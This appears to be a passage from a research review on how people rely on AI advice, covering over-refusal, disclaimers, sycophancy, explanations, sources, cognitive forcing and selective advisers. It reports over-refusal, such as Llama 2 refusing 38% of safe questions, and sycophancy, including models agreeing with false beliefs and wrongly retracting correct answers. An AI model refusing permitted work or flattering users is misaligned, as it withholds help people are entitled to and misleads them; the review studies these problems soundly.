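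Researchers usually measure over-refusal as the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that superficially resembled dangerous ones, and found that Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Developers have since reduced the problem. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, put the rate for its Claude 4 models well below 1%, but those requests were plainly harmless, so the improvement is smaller than the gap between the two figures. A model with a low average rate can also often refuse people whose ordinary work sounds dangerous, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or an engineer asking how a computer virus spreads.

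In *Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 experiment, 480 people judged different responses to requests that a model might consider risky. Giving general information without the dangerous details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People's reasons for wanting the information made little difference to their reactions. The experiment measured opinions of single responses, so it can't show how many people stop using a chatbot after a refusal.

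A flat refusal also leaves the user guessing why the model refused. "I can't help with that" could mean that the model lacks the information, that its developer forbids the subject, or that it has misunderstood the question. A user who knows the reason can look for another source or rephrase the question. Otherwise, they may assume that the model is bad at the whole subject and distrust it even on questions it could answer well.

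Blanket disclaimers are a milder version of the same problem. ChatGPT shows all users a notice that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. This is true, but the same notice covers a simple translation and an obscure legal citation, so it doesn't help users decide which to check. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people often accept wrong answers despite such warnings. Users may also suspect that the warning is there for the company's benefit. When Kim and colleagues asked people why the AI expressed doubt, one participant said it was trying to avoid responsibility in case it was wrong.

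A caveat is more useful when it specifies what is doubtful and what to do about it. For example, a chatbot could state an adult dose plainly and add that the user should confirm a child's dose with a pharmacist because it depends on weight. The user can then check that part of the answer and rely on the rest.

### What developers ask of their models

The main developers say they want to avoid both false confidence and needless caution. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. It says that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is justified, and criticises unnecessary caveats and refusals based on unlikely harms. It also asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to tell people what it won't help with so that they can look elsewhere. It says Claude should not flatter people or encourage reliance that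 they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in 2024, ranked the possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI has revised the document several times since, most recently in October 2026, but the ranking is still a useful way to think about the problem because it counts hedging as a drawback when the answer is right.

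When a model should hedge depends on how much worse each outcome is than the next, not just on their ranking. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 2 points, a hedged right answer 1, declining 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −4. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering confidently scores 6p − 4 points on average and hedging scores 2p − 1. The model should then decline when p is below 0.5, hedge when p is between 0.5 and 0.75, and answer confidently above that.

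If a confident wrong answer loses 10 points instead, as it might in medicine, the model should hedge when p is below 0.9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right should carry a caveat in a clinic but not in a pub quiz. A model that is equally cautious in both will be too cautious in the quiz or not cautious enough in the clinic.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way. The high guessing rates of some leading models, for example, are hard to reconcile with being open about uncertainty.

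### Warmth and flattery

People judge an AI system partly by its manner, which may have little to do with its accuracy. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that fluent language and a confident tone can create an illusion of competence. Warmth can have a similar effect. This is a problem for anyone trying to reduce under-reliance, because it is much easier to make a system friendlier than to make it more accurate.

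Making a model warmer can reduce its accuracy. In a 2025 study, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models made more mistakes than the originals, with error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on some tasks. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the users said they were sad. Users would therefore have reason to trust the warmer models less, even if they found them more pleasant.

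Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, and said the company had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. In experiments published the same year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model again. A company that judges its chatbot by user ratings or repeat visits may therefore be encouraging flattery.

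An unpleasant manner can also keep people from using a capable system. GPT-6.2 Astra scored very well on difficult tests, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that user feedback was mostly negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still had work to do to make the new models "nice to work with". But Mowshowitz's main complaint was that Astra often failed to understand what the user wanted. A friendlier tone would not fix that problem and might make users slower to notice it.

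Politeness and a human-like manner do no harm as long as people don't mistake them for evidence of accuracy. A developer can test for this by showing people right and wrong answers, each in a warm and a neutral style. If people accept more of the right answers and more of the wrong ones when the style is warm, warmth has increased their trust without helping them tell which answers are right.

### Admitting errors

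A model that admits a mistake gives the user useful information, provided it doesn't also apologise for right answers. Sycophancy makes this difficult. In a 2023 study, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues told AI assistants that their answers didn't seem right and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions, so users could learn almost nothing from its apologies about whether its answers were right.

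Suppose a user challenges all 100 answers in the opening example. If one model withdraws all 10 wrong answers and 45 of the right ones, fewer than one in five of its withdrawals are justified, and a user who believes them will lose 45 good answers. If a second model withdraws nine wrong answers and three right ones, three in four of its withdrawals are justified. The second model is more useful, even though it stands by one wrong answer.

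Admitting an error may still drive people away, since people in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues lost confidence in a statistical model after seeing its mistakes. Hiding errors is a poor solution because the user may act on them or discover them later. A more promising approach is to explain how far the error extends. If a chatbot has misread one column of a spreadsheet, it can list which totals are affected and which never used that column, so the user has a reason to recheck part of the work instead of discarding all of it. The explanation has to be correct, though, and a model that has just made one mistake may make another in describing it.

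### Asking clarifying questions

When a model is unsure, it can also ask the user what they want before it answers. This should reduce under-reliance, because people have less reason to reject advice that fits their needs. But asking can make them less careful.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people. Each person asked an AI assistant to plan three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half got a plan straight away. For each person, one plan met all the stated requirements and the other two each broke one requirement. For example, a plan for the smart lock might allow two weeks for installation when the instructions specified one.

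| Result | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions increased acceptance of correct plans by 15 percentage points and of flawed plans by 13. People who answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they did not report more trust in the assistant. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed the increased acceptance of flawed plans.

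Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. When the assistant asked no questions, the researchers chose randomly among the possible preferences, so people had more reason to want changes even when the plan was correct. Plans that fit people's preferences better could also take less time to read.

More worryingly, people in the group that answered questions accepted 60% of the flawed plans when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They correctly pointed out the mistake in 23% and 37% of cases, respectively. For example, being asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves seems to have made people less likely to notice that it would arrive too late.

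The value of clarifying questions therefore depends partly on how often the assistant makes mistakes. If 90 of every 100 plans were correct and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the questions would lead them to accept about 13.5 more correct plans and 1.3 more flawed ones. That would be worthwhile for choosing earbuds, but possibly not for planning a course of medicine.

People who later said they had noticed the specific mistake accepted the faulty paragraph only 24% of the time. Those who said they had merely suspected that something was wrong accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as people who had noticed nothing. An assistant that has asked about someone's preferences could therefore make such mistakes easier to notice by listing each requirement beside the part of the plan that is supposed to meet it, for example by putting "installed within one week" next to "delivery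 in two weeks".

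## Do explanations and evidence help people judge when to rely?

Explanations often make people more willing to follow an AI system, but they help people tell right advice from wrong mainly when they make the answer easy to check. Researchers had hoped that users who could see an AI's reasons would accept advice with good reasons behind it and reject advice with bad ones, which would reduce both under-reliance and over-reliance.

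Some explanations describe how a model reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words in a review that influenced it most. Others give reasons to believe the answer, such as a paragraph of supporting facts from a chatbot. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such a paragraph does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer.

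### Explanations that persuade

In early experiments, people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but this doesn't necessarily mean the explanations helped them judge when to rely on it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually far more accurate than the people. In one, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if they ignored the content of the explanations.

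Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw highlighted words or short written arguments. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw only the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not clearly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

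On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

The researchers also tried presenting the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not clearly improve, since people can suspect an answer is wrong without knowing a better one. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw expert-written explanations of this kind still found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

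Simpler models did not help people judge when to rely on them either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked did not follow it more closely when that would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting.

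### The cost of checking

Some of the conflict may come from how much work different explanations save. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the risk of following it. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people won't check it.

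Suppose a wrong answer is as bad for a user as losing 10 minutes, and doing the task alone takes five minutes. Testing a written rationale takes four minutes, while checking a solution drawn on the screen takes half a minute. If the advice fails the check, the user must then do the task alone. The table shows the expected loss in minutes for two users who expect the AI to be wrong at different rates.

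| Errors the user expects | Follow unchecked | Do the task alone | Check the rationale | Check the drawn solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3.5 |

If the AI gives only a rationale, the trusting user follows it blindly and the distrustful user ignores it. If it shows the drawn solution, both users do best by checking it. An easy, conclusive check can therefore reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, without the distrustful user first having to become more trusting.

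Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some people saw only its choice, while others also saw its route. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. People who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but not in the small and medium ones. In further experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or when they earned more for being right.

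The researchers measured only over-reliance, so they did not test the benefit to the distrustful user in the table, which is a prediction from their account. The drawn routes were also ideal explanations, because they were always correct when the AI was right and visibly broken when it was wrong.

A fluent rationale for a diagnosis seldom lets a doctor check the diagnosis without redoing the work. Suppose an AI system diagnoses pneumonia, citing a fever and a shadow on the left lung. The doctor can confirm the fever from the patient's record in seconds, but to find out whether the shadow is pneumonia, the doctor has to read the X-ray again, which is the original task. The system could also have produced an equally fluent rationale for a wrong diagnosis.

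Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to solutions of certain hard computing problems, which are slow to find but quick to check. They sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

| Result for people and AI together | Explanation allowed checking | Explanation did not |
|---|---|---|
| Better than either alone | 5 | 0 |
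| Better than either alone, but also without explanations | 0 | 3 |
| No better than the better of the two | 0 | 21 |

The split is very clean, but Fok and Weld both proposed the theory and decided which explanations allowed checking. There were only five successes, and they came from tasks such as mazes and trivia, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. Fok and Weld also note that some checks work in only one direction. If a suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the exit may still be correct because another route might reach it.

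### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Links to sources are the closest most chatbots come to a drawn route. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a fictional chatbot's answer, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but participants weren't told this. The last column of the table shows their estimated accuracy with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, assuming they would respond the same way.

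| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if the AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People who saw only the answer agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. The rise for right answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the effects of sources on right and wrong answers was statistically significant.

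With a chatbot that was usually right, an explanation alone would do slightly more good than sources alone, because users would have many right answers to accept and few wrong ones to catch. A bare answer would be by far the worst choice. In written comments, 28 participants mentioned going against the chatbot when it gave no explanation, and 29 when it gave no sources. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments who rejected three out of four correct one-line answers seem to have reacted the same way.

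Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. People spent about twice as long on a question when they clicked, so the extra time probably put many of them off. However, people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

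These sources were also unusually good. The researchers found that all the links were real and relevant and that the pages tended to be accurate. Some participants treated the presence of links as a sign of credibility, so a chatbot that attached impressive but irrelevant links could seem just as credible to people who didn't open them.

Contradictions helped people notice errors too. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. As models become more coherent, users will probably get fewer such clues. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so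 the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would lead people to reject good advice.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

An AI system can also do the research and leave the conclusion to the user. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with people who checked whether a chatbot's sentences were true. Their AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers varied which parts of its work the raters saw, with about 72 raters in each group.

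The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI's verdict was right on 60.5% of them. The table shows how often raters were right.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
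| Verdict | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| All of these and confidence | 84% | Worse | No clear change |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

(The "about 45%" follows from the other two figures in its row. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from having no AI help.)

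Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Wrong verdicts reduced accuracy most when they came with reasoning, which seems to have led raters to abandon correct judgements. A wrong verdict by itself did not significantly reduce accuracy, so the support around the verdict was more of a problem than the verdict itself.

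The quotations may have helped even when the AI's verdict was wrong because the quotations were sound. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by the final verdict, and an AI can find the right passage but misread it. A rater who sees only the passage may read it correctly.

The effort of checking explains only part of this. All forms of help, including the quotations, made raters slower, so the quotations must have made checking better, not just quicker. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the reasoning and verdict, whereas higher pay had reduced over-reliance in the mazes. Perhaps extra effort is enough to spot a route that goes through a wall, but not always enough to spot a flaw in a plausible argument.

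Withholding the answer is not enough to make reliance appropriate. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 400 people in which one form of advice implied the answer without stating it. This advice, a standing disclaimer, and highlighting of doubtful words each reduced over-reliance in some versions of the task but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. Unlike the help raters received in the DeepMind study, a hint does not give people something to check.

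The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, raters without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences. Showing raters quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing them the full output with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The assistant used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is several generations old, so a current model might still help practised raters.

### Why seeing how an algorithm works can lead people to overrule it

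Transparency can also make people reject good advice. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees of the fashion company Tapestry who decided how many of each product to send to each shop.

In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Sara Brown reports that the allocators accepted advice more often from an opaque algorithm than from a simple one. The simple algorithm, which advised on half of the decisions, was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales that anyone could follow. The other half of the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays, and the allocators could not see how it combined them. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well,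 overruling the simple one led to lower sales, lower revenue and more shops running out of stock.

DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees, ten of them decision makers, to find out why. When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, allocators looked for the cause and made up an explanation for what had gone wrong. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because allocators thought they understood the causes of sales better than they did.

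An allocator might plan to send five handbags to a shop when the average recommends 12. The allocator sees that one busy weekend raised the average, decides that it was a fluke, and sends five. Sometimes that will be right, but allocators can find an explanation like this for almost any surprising number, and they rarely learn how often the explanations are true. The opaque model gave them no basis for such explanations.

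People may reject a good prediction when its explanation conflicts with their existing beliefs. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment on explanations that list which factors influenced a prediction. People tend to read these factors as causes, so their own beliefs about what causes the outcome affect their decisions. For example, a manager who is sure that age doesn't matter may reject a good forecast after seeing age near the top of the list, even though age can be a useful predictor without being a cause.

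The Tapestry experiment does not prove that transparency caused the difference, because the two algorithms also had different histories. The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, and the researchers think this reassured people who were unsure what to do. They attribute the result to the combination of the colleagues' involvement and the allocators' inability to see the model's workings and find fault with them. A cleaner test would give both algorithms the same history and vary only what the allocators could see.

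Companies still have good reasons to show how their algorithms work. An allocator who knows that the average covers only three weeks can correct it before a holiday, and a fault in an opaque model may go unnoticed for longer. A company could also show allocators how often each of their reasons for overruling the algorithm led to better sales.

### Explanations for people who already trust too little

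We can learn little about sceptics from most of these experiments, because their participants were already inclined to follow the AI. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Its first answer was right in 34 cases, and people ended up disagreeing with it in only one of them. Explanations don't always persuade more reluctant people. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues in which some people hesitated to accept predictions from a model much more accurate than they were, even when the model explained its predictions.

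Some evidence from people with relevant experience is encouraging. When written reasons came with the AI's verdict, the tutors in the experiment by Chen and colleagues made about a quarter fewer errors on the examples the AI got right.

An explanation that only persuades can still help sceptics if the AI is accurate enough. At the rates in the DeepMind study, quotations with reasoning and a verdict would produce more right answers than quotations alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of cases. This threshold is only rough because those rates come from unusually hard sentences. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller forms of help worked better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than any of the assisted raters, so the raters gained mostly by deferring to it.

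A sceptic who accepts a fluent argument and later finds it was wrong may trust the next one even less. Checkable evidence is safer because users don't have to take it on trust. A lawyer who doubts a chatbot can open the judgment at the cited paragraph, and a finance manager can add up the three invoices behind a total. To reduce under-reliance, designers should make checking as quick as possible by showing the exact passage beside the claim instead of a link to a 60-page document.

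People cannot check many predictions against a source or a calculation. Nothing in a patient's file can confirm that a cancer will return within five years, and a longer explanation would not change that. People can still learn from how earlier predictions turned out. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), showing people the outcomes affected their trust more than showing them how the model worked.

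## Which ways of sharing the work get good advice used?

People use more good advice when they can adjust it and when they see it before settling on their own answer. Making them stop and think protects them from bad advice but probably also leads them to reject some good advice. Only letting the AI system decide some cases alone removes under-reliance altogether, but then nobody catches its mistakes in those cases.

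### Letting people adjust the advice

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested a remedy for the aversion they had found in earlier experiments. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model made the same predictions, and participants knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

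Most participants had to choose at the start between the model's predictions and their own. The researchers varied how much people could change the model's predictions if they chose it.

| What people could do to the model's predictions | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Move each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how little control people need before they will choose the model. When they could not change the predictions, 47% chose it. The share was 71% when they could move each prediction by up to five or 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was two. Moving a prediction by two percentiles does little to correct one that is off by 17, so people seem to want some say in the result more than the power to correct it. Those with a limit of two percentiles didn't use all of it, moving the predictions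 by 1.3 on average.

People often made the model's predictions worse by adjusting them. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten predictions using an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
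| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own predictions | 24.5 |

Limited adjustment did not measurably increase error, while free adjustment increased it by about two percentiles. People picked their own method, so the four groups may have differed in skill. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors.

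A rough calculation shows why the trade can be worthwhile. If these errors applied to the first experiment, the average error would be about 22.5 percentiles with the fixed model, which 32% chose, and about 19.5 with limited adjustment, which 76% chose. Adjustments could have raised the model's error to nearly 22 before the gain disappeared. Making everyone use the model unchanged would reduce the average error further, to 18.2, but people in the third experiment who had to do that were less satisfied, and employers can't always require it.

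The effect on over-reliance is less clear, because these experiments measured average error, not how often people accepted predictions they should have rejected. A tight limit on adjustments is dangerous when the user knows something the system doesn't. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County who noticed that a score was badly wrong could have done little to correct it if they had been allowed to move it by only one point. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy in such cases.

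Being able to adjust the model's predictions also improved people's opinion of it. Of those who had adjusted its predictions in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had used it without adjusting. The people who hadn't adjusted it had made no predictions of their own, so they hadn't learned how inaccurate those would be, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the model was no better for the people who adjusted it, so a company could raise trust in a poor system by adding a slider that lets users change its predictions.

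*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* later repeated the experiment and again found much less aversion when people could change the algorithm's output by a few per cent. Giving people influence over the algorithm's design did little to reduce aversion. Firms that consult staff while building a tool may therefore see little benefit if staff can't alter its answers.

People want control over predictions from other people as well as from algorithms. When Dietvorst and colleagues offered participants another person's predictions, letting them adjust those predictions raised the share who accepted them from 21% to 41%. When the predictions came from an algorithm, the share rose from 46% to 69%.

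### Answering before or after seeing the advice

A doctor who reads a scan before seeing the AI's opinion forms an independent judgement to check that opinion against. But if the doctor's judgement is wrong, taking the AI's advice means reversing a decision, which people find harder than making one. They have to reopen work they thought they had finished, and research on regret suggests that they feel worse about decisions they reversed, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

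*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's opinion with the X-ray. The other eight gave their own answers first, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer before seeing it. Almost all of the difference came from non-urgent findings. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully regardless of the AI's output.

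The effects on good and bad advice are clearest for findings on which experts usually agree, because the researchers took the majority view of at least ten radiologists as the truth. The table shows how often participants were right.

| | Saw the advice first | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Seeing the advice first gained two points when the AI was right and lost four when it was wrong. At those rates, seeing it first is better when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. But the differences are small, and 19 people are too few to be sure of them.

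The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept about 95% of the answers that the AI disputed. Their final accuracy was 90% and the AI's was 94%, which implies that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disputes. They therefore rejected almost all of its advice, whether it was good or bad. They also rated the AI as less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first did not take longer overall, as both groups spent a little over three minutes on each X-ray.

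A newer trial found less difference between the two orders. In 2025, Selin Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians difficult diagnostic cases and a chatbot built for the purpose. The clinician and the chatbot each assessed the case, and the chatbot then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on both views. Clinicians who saw the chatbot's assessment first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with ordinary reference materials scored 75%, and the chatbot alone scored 90%.

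The veterinary radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence figure when the AI disagreed with them, whereas these clinicians got an argument that addressed their own reasoning. That may be why answering first was less of a disadvantage for the clinicians, but we can't be certain because the two studies also differed in task, profession and the AI itself.

If the only goal is to reduce under-reliance, showing the advice first is better when the AI is clearly more accurate than its users. When nobody yet knows how accurate the AI is, it makes more sense for users to answer before seeing the advice, since their answers also provide the record needed to find out. A hospital could ask clinicians to answer first on one scan in ten and show the advice immediately on the rest.

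### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing is any technique that interrupts people before they can accept advice automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of it in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right 75% of the time.

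Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before it appeared. These three ways of making people think first worked about equally well, so the table combines them. It covers the first half of the task, finding the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to think first |
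|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but overall accuracy barely changed, partly because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. People must also have done worse on the questions where the AI was right. The averages in the table imply that they got about 72% of those right when they saw the suggestion immediately, and about 67% when they had to think first. The drop was also about five points in the second half of the task, choosing the replacement, although people's reliance on wrong suggestions fell only slightly there.

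A drop of that size could be due to chance, and the researchers did not set out to measure it. If the drop is real, forcing people to think raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by five when the AI was right. It would then improve overall accuracy only with an AI that is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points.

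Cognitive forcing also suits some people better than others. Most of the improvement on the full task came from participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking, and these participants also trusted and liked the system less with cognitive forcing. Participants in general found the system more complex with it. If cognitive forcing makes an optional tool annoying, some users may stop opening it, and the hospital will have replaced over-reliance with disuse.

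Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tried a gentler approach with people who were finding the shortest path through a network or correcting mistakes in a text. It gave them part of an explanation, so that they had to complete the check themselves. According to *AI Watchdog*, people accepted fewer wrong answers with partial explanations than with none, but showing the complete solution worked better still.

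*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) is unusual in measuring under-reliance too. In the study, 214 people judged AI-written drafts, such as a summary of product reviews or a tidied set of council minutes. Two of the five drafts were sound, and the researchers had planted a mistake in the plan behind each of the other three. Before giving a final verdict, some people had to identify an assumption in the AI's plan, some had to imagine what would happen if its most important step failed, and some did both.

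None of these prompts clearly reduced the rejection of sound drafts or the acceptance of flawed ones, compared with no prompt. The question about assumptions led to the most accurate verdicts in the raw averages, but it did worse than no prompt once the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. This evidence does not justify adding such questions to a writing tool.

### Advisers that know when to keep quiet

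An AI adviser can also do harm by speaking when it has little to add. Each time it contradicts an expert, the expert has to spend time working out who is right. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) propose advisers that speak only when the expected benefit exceeds that cost. A simplified version of the calculation, for a yes-or-no question on which the AI disagrees with the user, is:

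Value of speaking = a × (2p − 1) × V − c

Here p is the probability that the AI is right, a is the probability that the user accepts its advice, V is the value of a right answer over a wrong one, and c is the cost of the user's time. The term 2p − 1 is the chance of correcting a mistake minus the chance of introducing one.

Suppose a right answer is worth £200, and a doctor spends £20 worth of time on each disagreement with the AI. If the AI is 80% likely to be right and the doctor accepts 40% of its advice, showing the advice is worth 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) × £200 − £20, or £28. If the AI is only 55% likely to be right, showing the advice loses £12, so the system should withhold it. Users would then see fewer weak objections, which should reduce the fatigue that makes people ignore alerts.

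The formula implies that the adviser should withhold advice from the most reluctant users. If another doctor accepts only 10% of the same good advice, giving it loses £8. Withholding it saves that doctor's time but gives up the chance to correct some mistakes. An adviser tuned this way adapts to under-reliance without reducing it, so a hospital should record the withheld advice and check how much of it was right.

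In tests on real data with simulated users, Wolczynski and colleagues found that their advisers added more value than ordinary ones and did not make decisions worse. Simulated users can't show how real people interpret a lack of advice. A doctor who knows that the system gives advice when a mistake is likely may take no advice as approval and check less carefully, which would be a new kind of over-reliance.

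In the PRAIM study, published by Nora Eisemann and colleagues in 2025, German radiologists used a selective adviser with real patients. The AI system alerted them when they marked a mammogram as normal but it had classified the image as highly suspicious. It issued alerts for 3,959 of about 261,000 women. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women in those cases turned out to have breast cancer.

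The first reading had missed these 204 cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. The radiologists rejected nearly three-quarters of the alerts. Many of those rejections must have been right, since fewer than one in five of the alerts they accepted led to a cancer diagnosis, but the study could not establish how many cancers were among the alerts they rejected.

### Showing the two most likely answers

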